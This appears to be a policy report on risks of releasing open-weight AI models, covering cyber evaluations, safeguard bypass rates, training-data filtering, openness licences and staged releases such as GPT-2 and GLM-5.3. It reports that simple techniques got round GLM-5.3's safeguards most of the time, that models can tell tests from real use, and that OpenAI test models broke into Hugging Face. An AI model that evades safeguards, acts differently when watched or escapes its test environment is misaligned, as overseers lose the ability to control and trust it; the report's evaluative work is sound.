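The main weakness of marginal risk is easiest to see in an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose developers may publish any model that adds less than 5% to the misuse risk from the models already available. Ten releases follow, each adding 3% over the last. All ten pass as "not material", but the total risk is now

1.03<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.34

times what it was at the start, an increase of about 34%. By the 24th release it has doubled. The ten models could come from ten different companies, none of which broke the rule or did much harm on its own.

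Real misuse risk can't be measured in exact percentages, and better defences might offset some of the increase. But measurement error can make the problem worse. Some of the gpt-oss results had margins of error several percentage points wide. With tests this imprecise, an assessor could honestly report no measurable difference ten times in a row while the risk kept rising.

Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could each add a little risk and together bring open models to a high or critical level.

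One way to do this is to set a fixed threshold that describes what a model must not be able to do. OpenAI's definition of "High" in biology is an example, because it depends on whether the model gives a novice meaningful help, regardless of what rivals have published. Testers can make such a threshold measurable by comparing the model with human experts. On OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, the baseline was 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Testers could also compare each release with the baseline from a particular date. In the illustration, a 5% limit measured from the original baseline would have stopped the second release, which brought the total increase to 6.1%.

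Fixed thresholds also have problems. Whoever sets one usually has little evidence about how test scores translate into actual harm, and a company that sets its own can move it when a promising model comes too close. METR would like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. If new tests make changes necessary, it suggests that developers tell the public or outside reviewers before the evaluation begins. A company may still hold itself to a secret threshold, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

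A threshold can also stop making sense once a competitor has crossed it, since withholding a similar model then prevents little misuse. Marginal risk is the right measure of what withholding would achieve in that situation, but a decision-maker also needs an estimate of total risk to judge whether the overall danger has become too great.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes basing the level of scrutiny on how a release compares with the best closed models. Open-weight models that exceed them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. This would direct effort to the most unusual releases. But closed models keep improving too, so open-weight models could become steadily more dangerous without ever qualifying for the strictest treatment.

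The framework is more persuasive about what happens after a model's release. Others can weaken the model's protections by fine-tuning it, and frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes pre-release results less reliable. Under the framework, set triggers would therefore prompt a new evaluation. This could warn defenders and inform the next release, though it can't bring the weights back.

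### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Independent testers have mostly measured how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, rather than how much misuse risk a release adds. Greg Brockman wants defenders to use this lag as a head start.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded beginners to work that requires more than ten years' experience. It also tested them in The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for the closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases.

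The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, took a similar approach in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and combined results from several benchmarks into one scale. Barry's later comparison for the research group Epoch AI used Epoch AI's own cyber index.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Approximate gap on cyber tasks |
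|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 in simulated networks |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 5 months on short tasks, over 7 in The Last Ones |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figures suggest that the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Barry's figure is larger, but his index uses different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again. Estimates also vary with the kind of work. AISI places less weight on its simulated networks because it has only a few of them and because a model that knows enough about hacking may still get stuck there if it plans badly over long periods. The networks are easier to attack than well-protected real ones because they have no active defenders. But AISI may have slightly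 underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

The comparison also includes cost. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at an attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude, so a weaker model may be good enough for someone who can keep trying.

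The open-weight model can still add risk despite being four months behind. CAISI tested the newest closed models without the filters and other outer safeguards that ordinary users face. A criminal would have to get past those safeguards to make full use of a closed model. The open-weight model has no lasting safeguards, so it may be the most capable model available to that person.

The choice of baseline made a large difference for Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, while the model was available only as a hosted service. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It was also tested on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn each of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack, or exploit. Kimi K3 never gained complete control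 of its target, whereas the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Kimi K3 looks unremarkable next to those models, but it was a clear advance over GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps in the simulated network and scored 24% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, while Kimi K3 scored 32%. Kimi K3 completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once given initial access. An assessor could call the added risk negligible or substantial, depending on whether they thought criminals could make effective use of the closed models.

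### How readily GLM-5.2 refuses

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse dangerous tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, but it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in the test.

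CAISI's results were more mixed. It wrote 30 requests for hacking help with a stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But the model carried out all ten exploit-building tasks without objecting. Those tasks had no stated criminal purpose, and a security researcher might have good reasons to request the same work. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

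The results are compatible if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to stated intent. SaferAI's finding of no refusals is a fair warning about the tasks it used, but too broad a description of the model. Refusals also matter less for open weights than for a hosted service. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it measured only what users could get through prompts.

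### The dispute over GLM-5.3

When AISI published its comparison in July, it warned that the result could not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. Within weeks, Z.ai came close with GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported Z.ai's own figure of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. That was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

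Anthropic published its evaluation, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. It found that the model could build complete exploits on its own and that simple techniques could get round its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The report concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious people, but recognised that defenders could use them too.

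*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a harder test of 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of cases, compared with 6% for Mythos. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, both scored zero on that test. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

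Some of these numbers are too small to be strong evidence. A difference of 50 to 56 could easily be due to chance, and so could the step from zero successes to four on the harder test, which Anthropic interpreted as crossing a threshold. The browser experiment is more impressive because the model found new flaws in real software. Two months earlier, Kimi K3 had failed to gain full control of any ExploitBench target. Together, these two results are good evidence that GLM-5.3 added to what people could do with open weights.

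Others have also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. CAISI had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment 12 days before Anthropic's. In October, the security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once and never completed the other ten. This was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

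Anthropic's comparison of safeguards deserves more scepticism than its capability tests. The company sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3 and benefits if customers consider open-weight models dangerous. It also tested simple techniques, and Claude's success against those is weak evidence that it would resist a patient attacker. Reports about Fable in June suggested that users can sometimes bypass Anthropic's safeguards too. Attackers can probably get some help from Claude in practice, and a fair comparison would measure GLM-5.3 against that.

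*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) summarises an article in which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected that the predicted harm had not appeared. Lambert pointed out that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

The lack of known attacks in the month after GLM-5.3's release is some evidence against the more urgent warnings. If the model had immediately let unskilled criminals break into well-defended companies, there would probably have been some sign of it. The evidence against a gradual increase in ordinary break-ins is weaker, because a month is a short time to plan and discover an attack, and victims often can't tell which model an intruder used. When the model runs on the attacker's own machine, no provider has records of its use.

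An estimate of added risk should also count defensive uses. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in Linux. Once developers fix a flaw, attackers can no longer exploit it. Capability tests can't show whether GLM-5.3 has made software safer or less safe overall, because that depends on how many flaws people fix and how many they exploit.

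### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Since safeguards added to a finished model don't last, some researchers have tried to prevent it from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They listed terms, such as "pathogen", that often occur in documents on dangerous biology, and flagged every training document that contained at least two. In the strictest version, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents during the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

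The team then trained several models from scratch that differed only in their data and any additional safeguards. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about potentially dangerous biology, but the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The researchers also tried to teach the missing knowledge back. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards the team added after training. An attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, which takes more data and effort than recovering something the model has already learned.

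However, the filtered models could still use the relevant information when the team included it in a request, as a search tool might. A safeguard added after training helped with this, but no combination of defenses the researchers tested stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and provided the information. Filtering may therefore do little to stop someone who has the right documents and needs help understanding them.

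It is also uncertain how well the results apply to frontier models. The team's models were small, and even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. A much more capable model might work out some of the removed facts from general science. The researchers checked for losses in *unrelated* abilities, so the results are less reassuring for a vaccine researcher, who may need some of the knowledge that the filter removes.

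OpenAI had less success with a weaker form of filtering. For gpt-oss, it removed some hazardous material and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to do worse in biology than o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets, but it did about as well. This suggests that light filtering achieves little. It does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because half a dataset may be enough for a large model to learn the subject.

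In July 2026, Thinking Machines still described removing dangerous specialised knowledge as a research question. Even if it works for biology, it is unlikely to help much with hacking. A model that writes and repairs software well has already learned most of what it needs to attack software, and a developer could hardly filter that knowledge out without ruining the model's ability to program. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to retrain it from scratch, at great expense, or keep the weights private.

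## Choosing which components to publish and under what licence

A developer that decides to publish a model's weights must also choose which other components to publish and under what licence. The licence determines what people may lawfully do with the published components.

### The Open Source AI Definition

In 2024, the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the list of approved open-source software licences, published its Open Source AI Definition. Under the definition, an AI system is open source only if people are free to use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

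Programmers change ordinary software by editing its source code, so an open-source program has to come with that code. The definition asks for the materials that people need to change an AI system:

- The weights and other settings, under terms that the Initiative approves.
- The complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under approved licences.
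- Information about the training data that is detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

The data information must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, even for a fee, and explain where to get it. The same requirements apply when a company calls only the weights open source.

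The developer does not always have to supply the data itself. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who helped draft the definition concluded that the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a system than the data did. The law can also prevent developers from sharing data. Copyright law may permit training on a text but not redistributing it, and a work can be in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another, so a developer can't always promise others that they may use it. Similarly, a hospital may be allowed to train a model on patient records but not to pass them on. If it describes the records in enough detail, another hospital can build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. According to the same document, developers must share any data that can lawfully be copied and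 reshared. This is stricter than the definition itself, which requires a list of the public data.

Critics consider the definition too weak. Smith and colleagues explain that some regard training data as the equivalent of source code because the weights encode statistical patterns drawn from it. Without the data, outsiders can't reproduce a model faithfully or search for everything it might have learned. The Initiative replies that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, while proprietary developers kept training on material they may use but not share. Mozilla's *Open Source AI Definition* accepts the compromise because a stricter rule would disqualify much otherwise open-source development. Mozilla is also trying to make open datasets more common.

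The Initiative's reply is convincing for a model trained on patient records, but less so for general-purpose language models, since the K2 Team published training data on a large scale with K2-Horizon. The definition is nevertheless more demanding than its critics sometimes suggest, because a developer that keeps its data private must still account for all of it. A more practical weakness is that nobody is responsible for deciding whether a description is detailed enough. The Initiative reviews legal terms but not individual AI systems, and few outsiders could afford to retrain a large model to test a description.

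Before the definition was finished, volunteers tested it on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. The Initiative does not treat these results as certifications.

### The Model Openness Framework

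White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, separate two things that people often call openness. Completeness is how many of a model's components the developer has published. Openness, in their narrower sense, is whether the licences let people use those components freely. The framework covers 17 components in three classes, and each class includes everything in the one before it:

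- Class III, Open Model: the architecture, final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card, which summarises the training data without containing it.
- Class II, Open Tooling: also the code for training, testing and running the model, the evaluation code and data, and supporting libraries.
- Class I, Open Science: also a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and intermediate checkpoints.

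In White and colleagues' framework, only completeness is a matter of degree. A developer that leaves out its training code can still qualify for Class III, but one that puts a restrictive licence on the weights gets no class. They classify BLOOM as only "source-available" because its licence restricts how people may use it. Solaiman had placed the same model at the fully open end of her gradient, which mainly reflects what outsiders can obtain.

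The Open Source Initiative suggests that its own requirements fall somewhere between Class II and Class I of the framework. Its definition requires the code that prepared the data, which only Class I includes, but not intermediate checkpoints or data that the developer can't share. A medical model trained on confidential records could therefore be open source without ever qualifying for Class I.

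A yes-or-no definition is useful to an official deciding whether a model qualifies for a grant or a legal exemption. It is less useful to a researcher choosing between models, because a model missing one component gets the same verdict as one released only as weights. Grades give the researcher more information, but companies can advertise the lowest grade. DeepSeek's R1 received a Class III rating in January 2025, as Smith and colleagues report, and could be called an "Open Model" although DeepSeek had not disclosed its training data.

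OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the Initiative's definition did not gain support and that measuring openness component by component is probably the better approach. It probably is better for comparing models, but it doesn't determine who may use the term "open source", so anyone who wants that term to keep a fixed meaning still needs a threshold.

### Three releases, component by component

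DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and the first version of Apertus 70B are all free to download, but their developers published very different amounts of material. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025. The table is based on the developers' own model pages and NVIDIA's description of Kimi K3's training data. The last two rows apply the definition and the framework to what those pages list.

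| Component | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 | Apertus 70B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code to run the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | None among the files | Mentioned in the licence, with no link to any | Yes |
| Training data | No | No | Scripts to reconstruct it |
| Information about the data | Broad categories only | "Undisclosed" | Detailed |
| Intermediate checkpoints | None among the files | None mentioned | Yes |
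| Licence | MIT | Moonshot's own, with conditions for large businesses | Apache 2.0, plus a use policy at download |
| Open Source AI Definition | Fails on data information and training code | Fails on data information and licence | Has the main components, but the use policy is a possible obstacle |
| Model Openness Framework | Class III at most | No class | Close to Class I |

DeepSeek's published file list for V4-Pro consists mainly of dozens of weight files, most of them 13.9 gigabytes, with folders for encoding text and running the model. The company's model card, *DeepSeek-V4*, divides the pretraining data into "public data" from the internet and "licensed data" from third parties. A skilled person could not build anything equivalent from this description.

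Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509* links to scripts for reconstructing the training data and offers checkpoints from different stages of training. The European Open Source AI Index, which checks 14 features of each model, found documented data and code for both the base model and the version fine-tuned for users. In early September 2025, the main things it listed as missing were a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper and a ready-made package for running the model. The team published its paper later that month.

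Despite its openness, Apertus performed close to comparable models on six tests of general language understanding. Its 70-billion-parameter version averaged 67.5%, compared with 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. But both competitors were about a year old, and none of the three is near today's frontier. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

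The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. The model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, describes it as fully open, "including all data and training recipes". But in the same card the team promised the technical report, training pipelines and intermediate checkpoints for "the coming weeks", so at launch the new version was less complete than its predecessor. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5*, an evaluation of the team's public summary of its training data, notes that the summary mentions web crawlers without explaining how the team used them.

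Apertus is released under the Apache licence, but people who download it from Hugging Face must also share their email address and username and accept a use policy. In *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a participant pointed to a clause in the policy that requires users to indemnify the two universities against claims arising from their use of the model. The Apache licence has no such requirement, and the participant thought it could count as an additional restriction. Researchers can still study the model, but people can disagree about whether the release is "fully open".

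Olmo 3.1, from the American non-profit Ai2, is another fully open model. The *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct* names the datasets for each stage of training and says that Ai2 is releasing all its code, checkpoints and logs. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* also lists the full training data and a detailed technical report among the released components. The largest Olmo 3.1 models have 32 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

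Open releases rarely include the data recipe that the Open Source AI Definition asks for. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none did. Mozilla printed the ten criteria of the Open Source Initiative's older definition beside this comparison, but those cover software, and the data requirement comes from the AI definition. Some developers do release more than weights. In the report's introduction, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing weights, data and training code. But open-weight models without the data information are now so common that Mozilla has to explain, in a report on "open source AI", that "open" usually means downloadable weights.

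### What different licences forbid

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use by anyone, including commercial use, as long as users keep the copyright and licence notices. By choosing MIT for V4, DeepSeek gave up the right to charge competitors that host the model. Other open licences require anyone who shares a modified version to do so under the same terms, which the Open Source AI Definition allows.

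Software licences are less certain to work for weights. White and colleagues argue that weights are data, and that most permissive licences don't clearly address the right to modify and redistribute data. They worry that a developer could demand royalties once many people depend on its model, and describe the question as an untested "legal gray area". In May, the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models, to try to remove this doubt. It covers patents, database rights and trade secrets as well as copyright, and NVIDIA plans to use it for future models in four of its families, including Nemotron.

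Community licences make a model free for most users but set conditions for some, usually large companies. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, for example, requires companies that sell access to language models to get a separate agreement if their revenue exceeds $20 million. That figure includes the revenue of all their affiliates, whether or not it comes from AI. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither condition applies to internal use, so a large bank can run the model for its own staff without asking Moonshot.

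Cloud providers are the most affected. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 contained only the rule about displaying the name. When the K3 weights came out, seven providers were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The new condition weakens one of the main benefits of open weights, the freedom to choose among competing hosts, because Moonshot can refuse to make an agreement with a host. Some other developers forbid people to train new models on their models' outputs, which can shut out researchers as well as competitors.

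Responsible-use licences, such as the OpenRAIL licence for BLOOM, permit free use except for purposes the developer considers harmful. They let a developer publish a model without approving of everything people might do with it. But the Open Source Initiative requires open source AI to be usable for any purpose, so a model whose licence bans even obviously harmful uses does not qualify as open source. The Initiative leaves rules about safe development and use to governments and other bodies.

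Developers may find all these restrictions difficult to enforce because they can't monitor private copies and because it is still unsettled whether copyright protects weights. If it doesn't, a developer may have to rely on a contract, which usually binds only the people who accepted it. As the forum discussion of Apertus shows, someone who accepts the use policy can pass on an unmodified copy under Apache 2.0, and the next person then has to follow only the Apache licence.

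A commercial condition like Moonshot's is easier to enforce than a ban on misuse because the large hosts it targets advertise their services openly. A responsible-use licence may still help a developer act against a known business, but the developer still has to decide whether the weights are safe to publish.

Many models carry no clear licence. In the sample that *Open Source AI Discovery* examined, 58% had an "unknown" licence and only 28% used MIT or Apache 2.0. Without a licence, an organisation can't be sure that it may copy or modify the model, even if the developer meant to let everyone do so.

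### Recognising open-washing

Open-washing means presenting a model as open while withholding components or freedoms that the word implies. DeepSeek's V4 is a mild case. DeepSeek calls the most capable version "the best open-source model available today" on the model's page, but the release does not include the training code or information about the training data. Moonshot's licence is more restrictive, but the company is more careful with its language, and Willison credits it for consistently saying "open weight".

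Some misuse of the term "open source" comes from confusion. White and colleagues note that many developers don't realise that open-source licences were designed for conventional software. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have a licence the Initiative approves, but adds that this doesn't mean they meet its AI definition. Companies also have reasons to use the term loosely, because it can win over customers and policymakers, and the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties.

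The simplest check is to read the licence file instead of a label on a website. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3 lists a "Modified MIT License", but the licence no longer uses that name and contains conditions that a reader would not expect from MIT. For a fine-tuned model, the original model's licence is also worth reading. White and colleagues found people releasing modified models under Apache 2.0 when the original licences did not allow it, which could cause legal trouble for anyone who relied on the new label.

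The next step is to check what the developer has published. A release that lacks training code or describes its data only as "public" or "high-quality" isn't open source, however permissive the licence. If the developer promises to publish more material later, the release shouldn't be called open source until they do.

### When an AI system counts as a digital public good

The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies open-source software, open data and similar resources that meet safeguards against harm and support the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Its standard was not designed for AI, and the Alliance had not recognised any AI system when Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, examined how the standard should change. Their study for the United Nations University, with funding from the Asian Development Bank, draws on interviews, a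 workshop and a survey of 37 people.

Stinckwich and colleagues treat openness as a matter of degree and recommend the Model Openness Framework as the reference for assessing it. They also want the standard to include:

- a way to handle training data in the public interest;
- evidence that a system is ready for use by public bodies;
- a small set of mandatory indicators of public value and risk.

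Developers and others responsible for a system would have to state who is accountable for what and how people can seek redress. Funding and renewal would depend on regular reports about the results as well as the original designation.

These are recommendations to the Alliance, and their effect would depend largely on the class of openness it required. Class III would admit models whose training data only the developer can inspect. Class I would exclude a health model trained on confidential records, even if clinics in poor countries benefited from it. The Asian Development Bank also warns in its foreword that requiring full openness of data and weights could increase misuse and so work against the public interest.

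Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, notes in his foreword that even a Class I release might not be a public good if most people lack the means to use it. The study therefore recommends public-interest access to computing power and support for local evaluation, neither of which a licence can provide.

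## Releasing a model in stages

After deciding which parts of a model to publish, a developer can release them in stages. It widens access step by step and gathers evidence between steps, so that it can stop if it finds problems. OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 made the method widely known, and people still cite it both for and against staging.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model in four sizes but at first published only the smallest. In its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company explained that people could use the largest version to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It released the other three sizes over almost nine months.

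| Date in 2019 | Size of the published model | What OpenAI provided with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A research paper and samples from the largest model |
| May | 355 million | A dataset of text written by all four sizes, for research on detection |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a template agreement for sharing models with partners |
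| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI could not recall any of these weights once they were released. It released the smaller models first, so any early mistakes would have involved weaker models. Meanwhile, teams at Cornell, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied the larger ones under agreements with the company, looking at credibility, bias, detection and use by extremists. Irene Solaiman, who later devised the six levels of access, was the lead author of OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

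In one of the Cornell surveys, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In a later survey, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the next size up 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The last increase was much smaller than the one before it, which was a reason to think that publishing the largest model would change little. The Middlebury team's results were less reassuring, because it fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

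OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low for a detector to be used alone. For example, if 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and the detector classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 written by people, so only about one in six flagged articles would be machine-written. Text from larger models was harder to detect, but training the detector on that text made it more reliable. OpenAI gave this as a reason for publishing the largest model, but acknowledged that the release would also help people evade detection.

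Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and making its results harder to reproduce. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. This fits the view that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, but OpenAI had not yet released the largest model during those months, so the finding doesn't show what would have happened without the delay.

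There is better evidence that the delay did not keep the technology from others. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI published the third size, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy. They estimated that repeating their work would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. For the last two and a half months of the delay, OpenAI was withholding a model while a close substitute was free to download.

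### A ladder of five steps

OpenAI had no hosted service for its language models in early 2019. Developers that have one can stage the release of a single model by changing who may use it and how. Thinking Machines Lab lists monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and the vetting of defenders among the options. With internal use at the start and published weights at the end, a full sequence could look like this:

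| Step | Evidence that should permit the next step | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff have measured the model's dangerous abilities with its refusals removed, and its agents stay inside their test environments | Almost everything, including the model's existence, but not damage by an agent that gets out |
| Outside testers | Specialists find no ability above a limit that the developer set beforehand, or can't get past the safeguards that hosted users will face | The testers' access, but not what they have learned |
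| Monitored hosted access | Records show what misuse people attempt, how often the safeguards stop it and how quickly staff close gaps | Accounts, filters and the model version, but not answers already given |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers' training does not unlock dangerous help, and a version that staff have made as dangerous as they can stays within the limit | Customised models and the fine-tuning service |
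| Published weights | No further step remains, but the results should inform decisions about the next model | Nothing about the copies people have downloaded |

The first step carries some risk. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, and OpenAI had not yet decided whether to release them.

Publishing a model's weights after hosted access is harder to justify than the earlier steps because much of the evidence no longer applies. If a hosted model causes no known harm for six months, the filters and account bans may be responsible, and people who download the weights will face neither. A developer can learn more from its records by examining the requests it blocked and testing how the model would have answered them without the filters. Hosted fine-tuning is more similar to a weight release because people who have the weights will also retrain the model. But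 a malicious customer has reason to hide their intentions from a provider that can inspect the training data, so the provider has to do its own worst-case training to get the missing evidence.

### GLM-5.3 in August 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting software flaws, Axios reported. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

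On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened the model to every subscriber to its coding plan, and several other companies' coding tools offered early access, the Chinese technology site DoNews reported. Subscriptions started at $18 a month. The two-week delay applied only to the weights. Z.ai required vetting only for the sensitive exploit features, which eWeek says were restricted to selected security partners with separate access in controlled environments.

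Z.ai described three layers of defence for the hosted model. The first detected and blocked abusive requests before they reached the model, the second checked the purpose of a task while the model worked on it, and the third was the model's training to refuse. Z.ai said only the third would still work once the weights were public, according to *Anthropic Report Names Zhipu's GLM-5.3* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times.

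The Chinese news site iFeng reported that the API opened on 19 August and that Z.ai confirmed the weights would follow on Friday of the next week. Before then, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence. The Chinese technology site IT Home reported that Z.ai announced the release of the full model's weights on the evening of 28 August, two weeks after the launch. The Italian company Noze gives the release date as 25 August, which is probably when Z.ai created the online folder that holds the weights.

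Z.ai has published little about its safety work on GLM-5.3. At the launch, it promised to limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while preserving its value for defence. When the weights came out later, Li Zixuan of Z.ai said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber abilities. But in the model card, the company doesn't describe the evaluation, give refusal rates or explain what it changed. It writes only that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it extended the later stages of training.

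The scores in the card suggest that either the work did not make the model measurably weaker or Z.ai did not test it again. The card gives 84.5% on CyberGym, the test of finding flaws, and 54.4% on ExploitBench. Z.ai had announced the same scores on 14 August, before the two weeks began, as the business news outlet Yicai reported that day.

The security partners' published results also concern the model's usefulness more than its safety. Z.ai had worked with Tsinghua University, the security company Qi An Xin, Tencent's Xuanwu team and others since GLM-5.2. Yicai reports that together they found the more than 2,400 flaws in 269 projects that Z.ai credits to its models, and began reporting them to national vulnerability databases. This work is valuable, but it doesn't show how easily a stranger could use the model to commit crimes.

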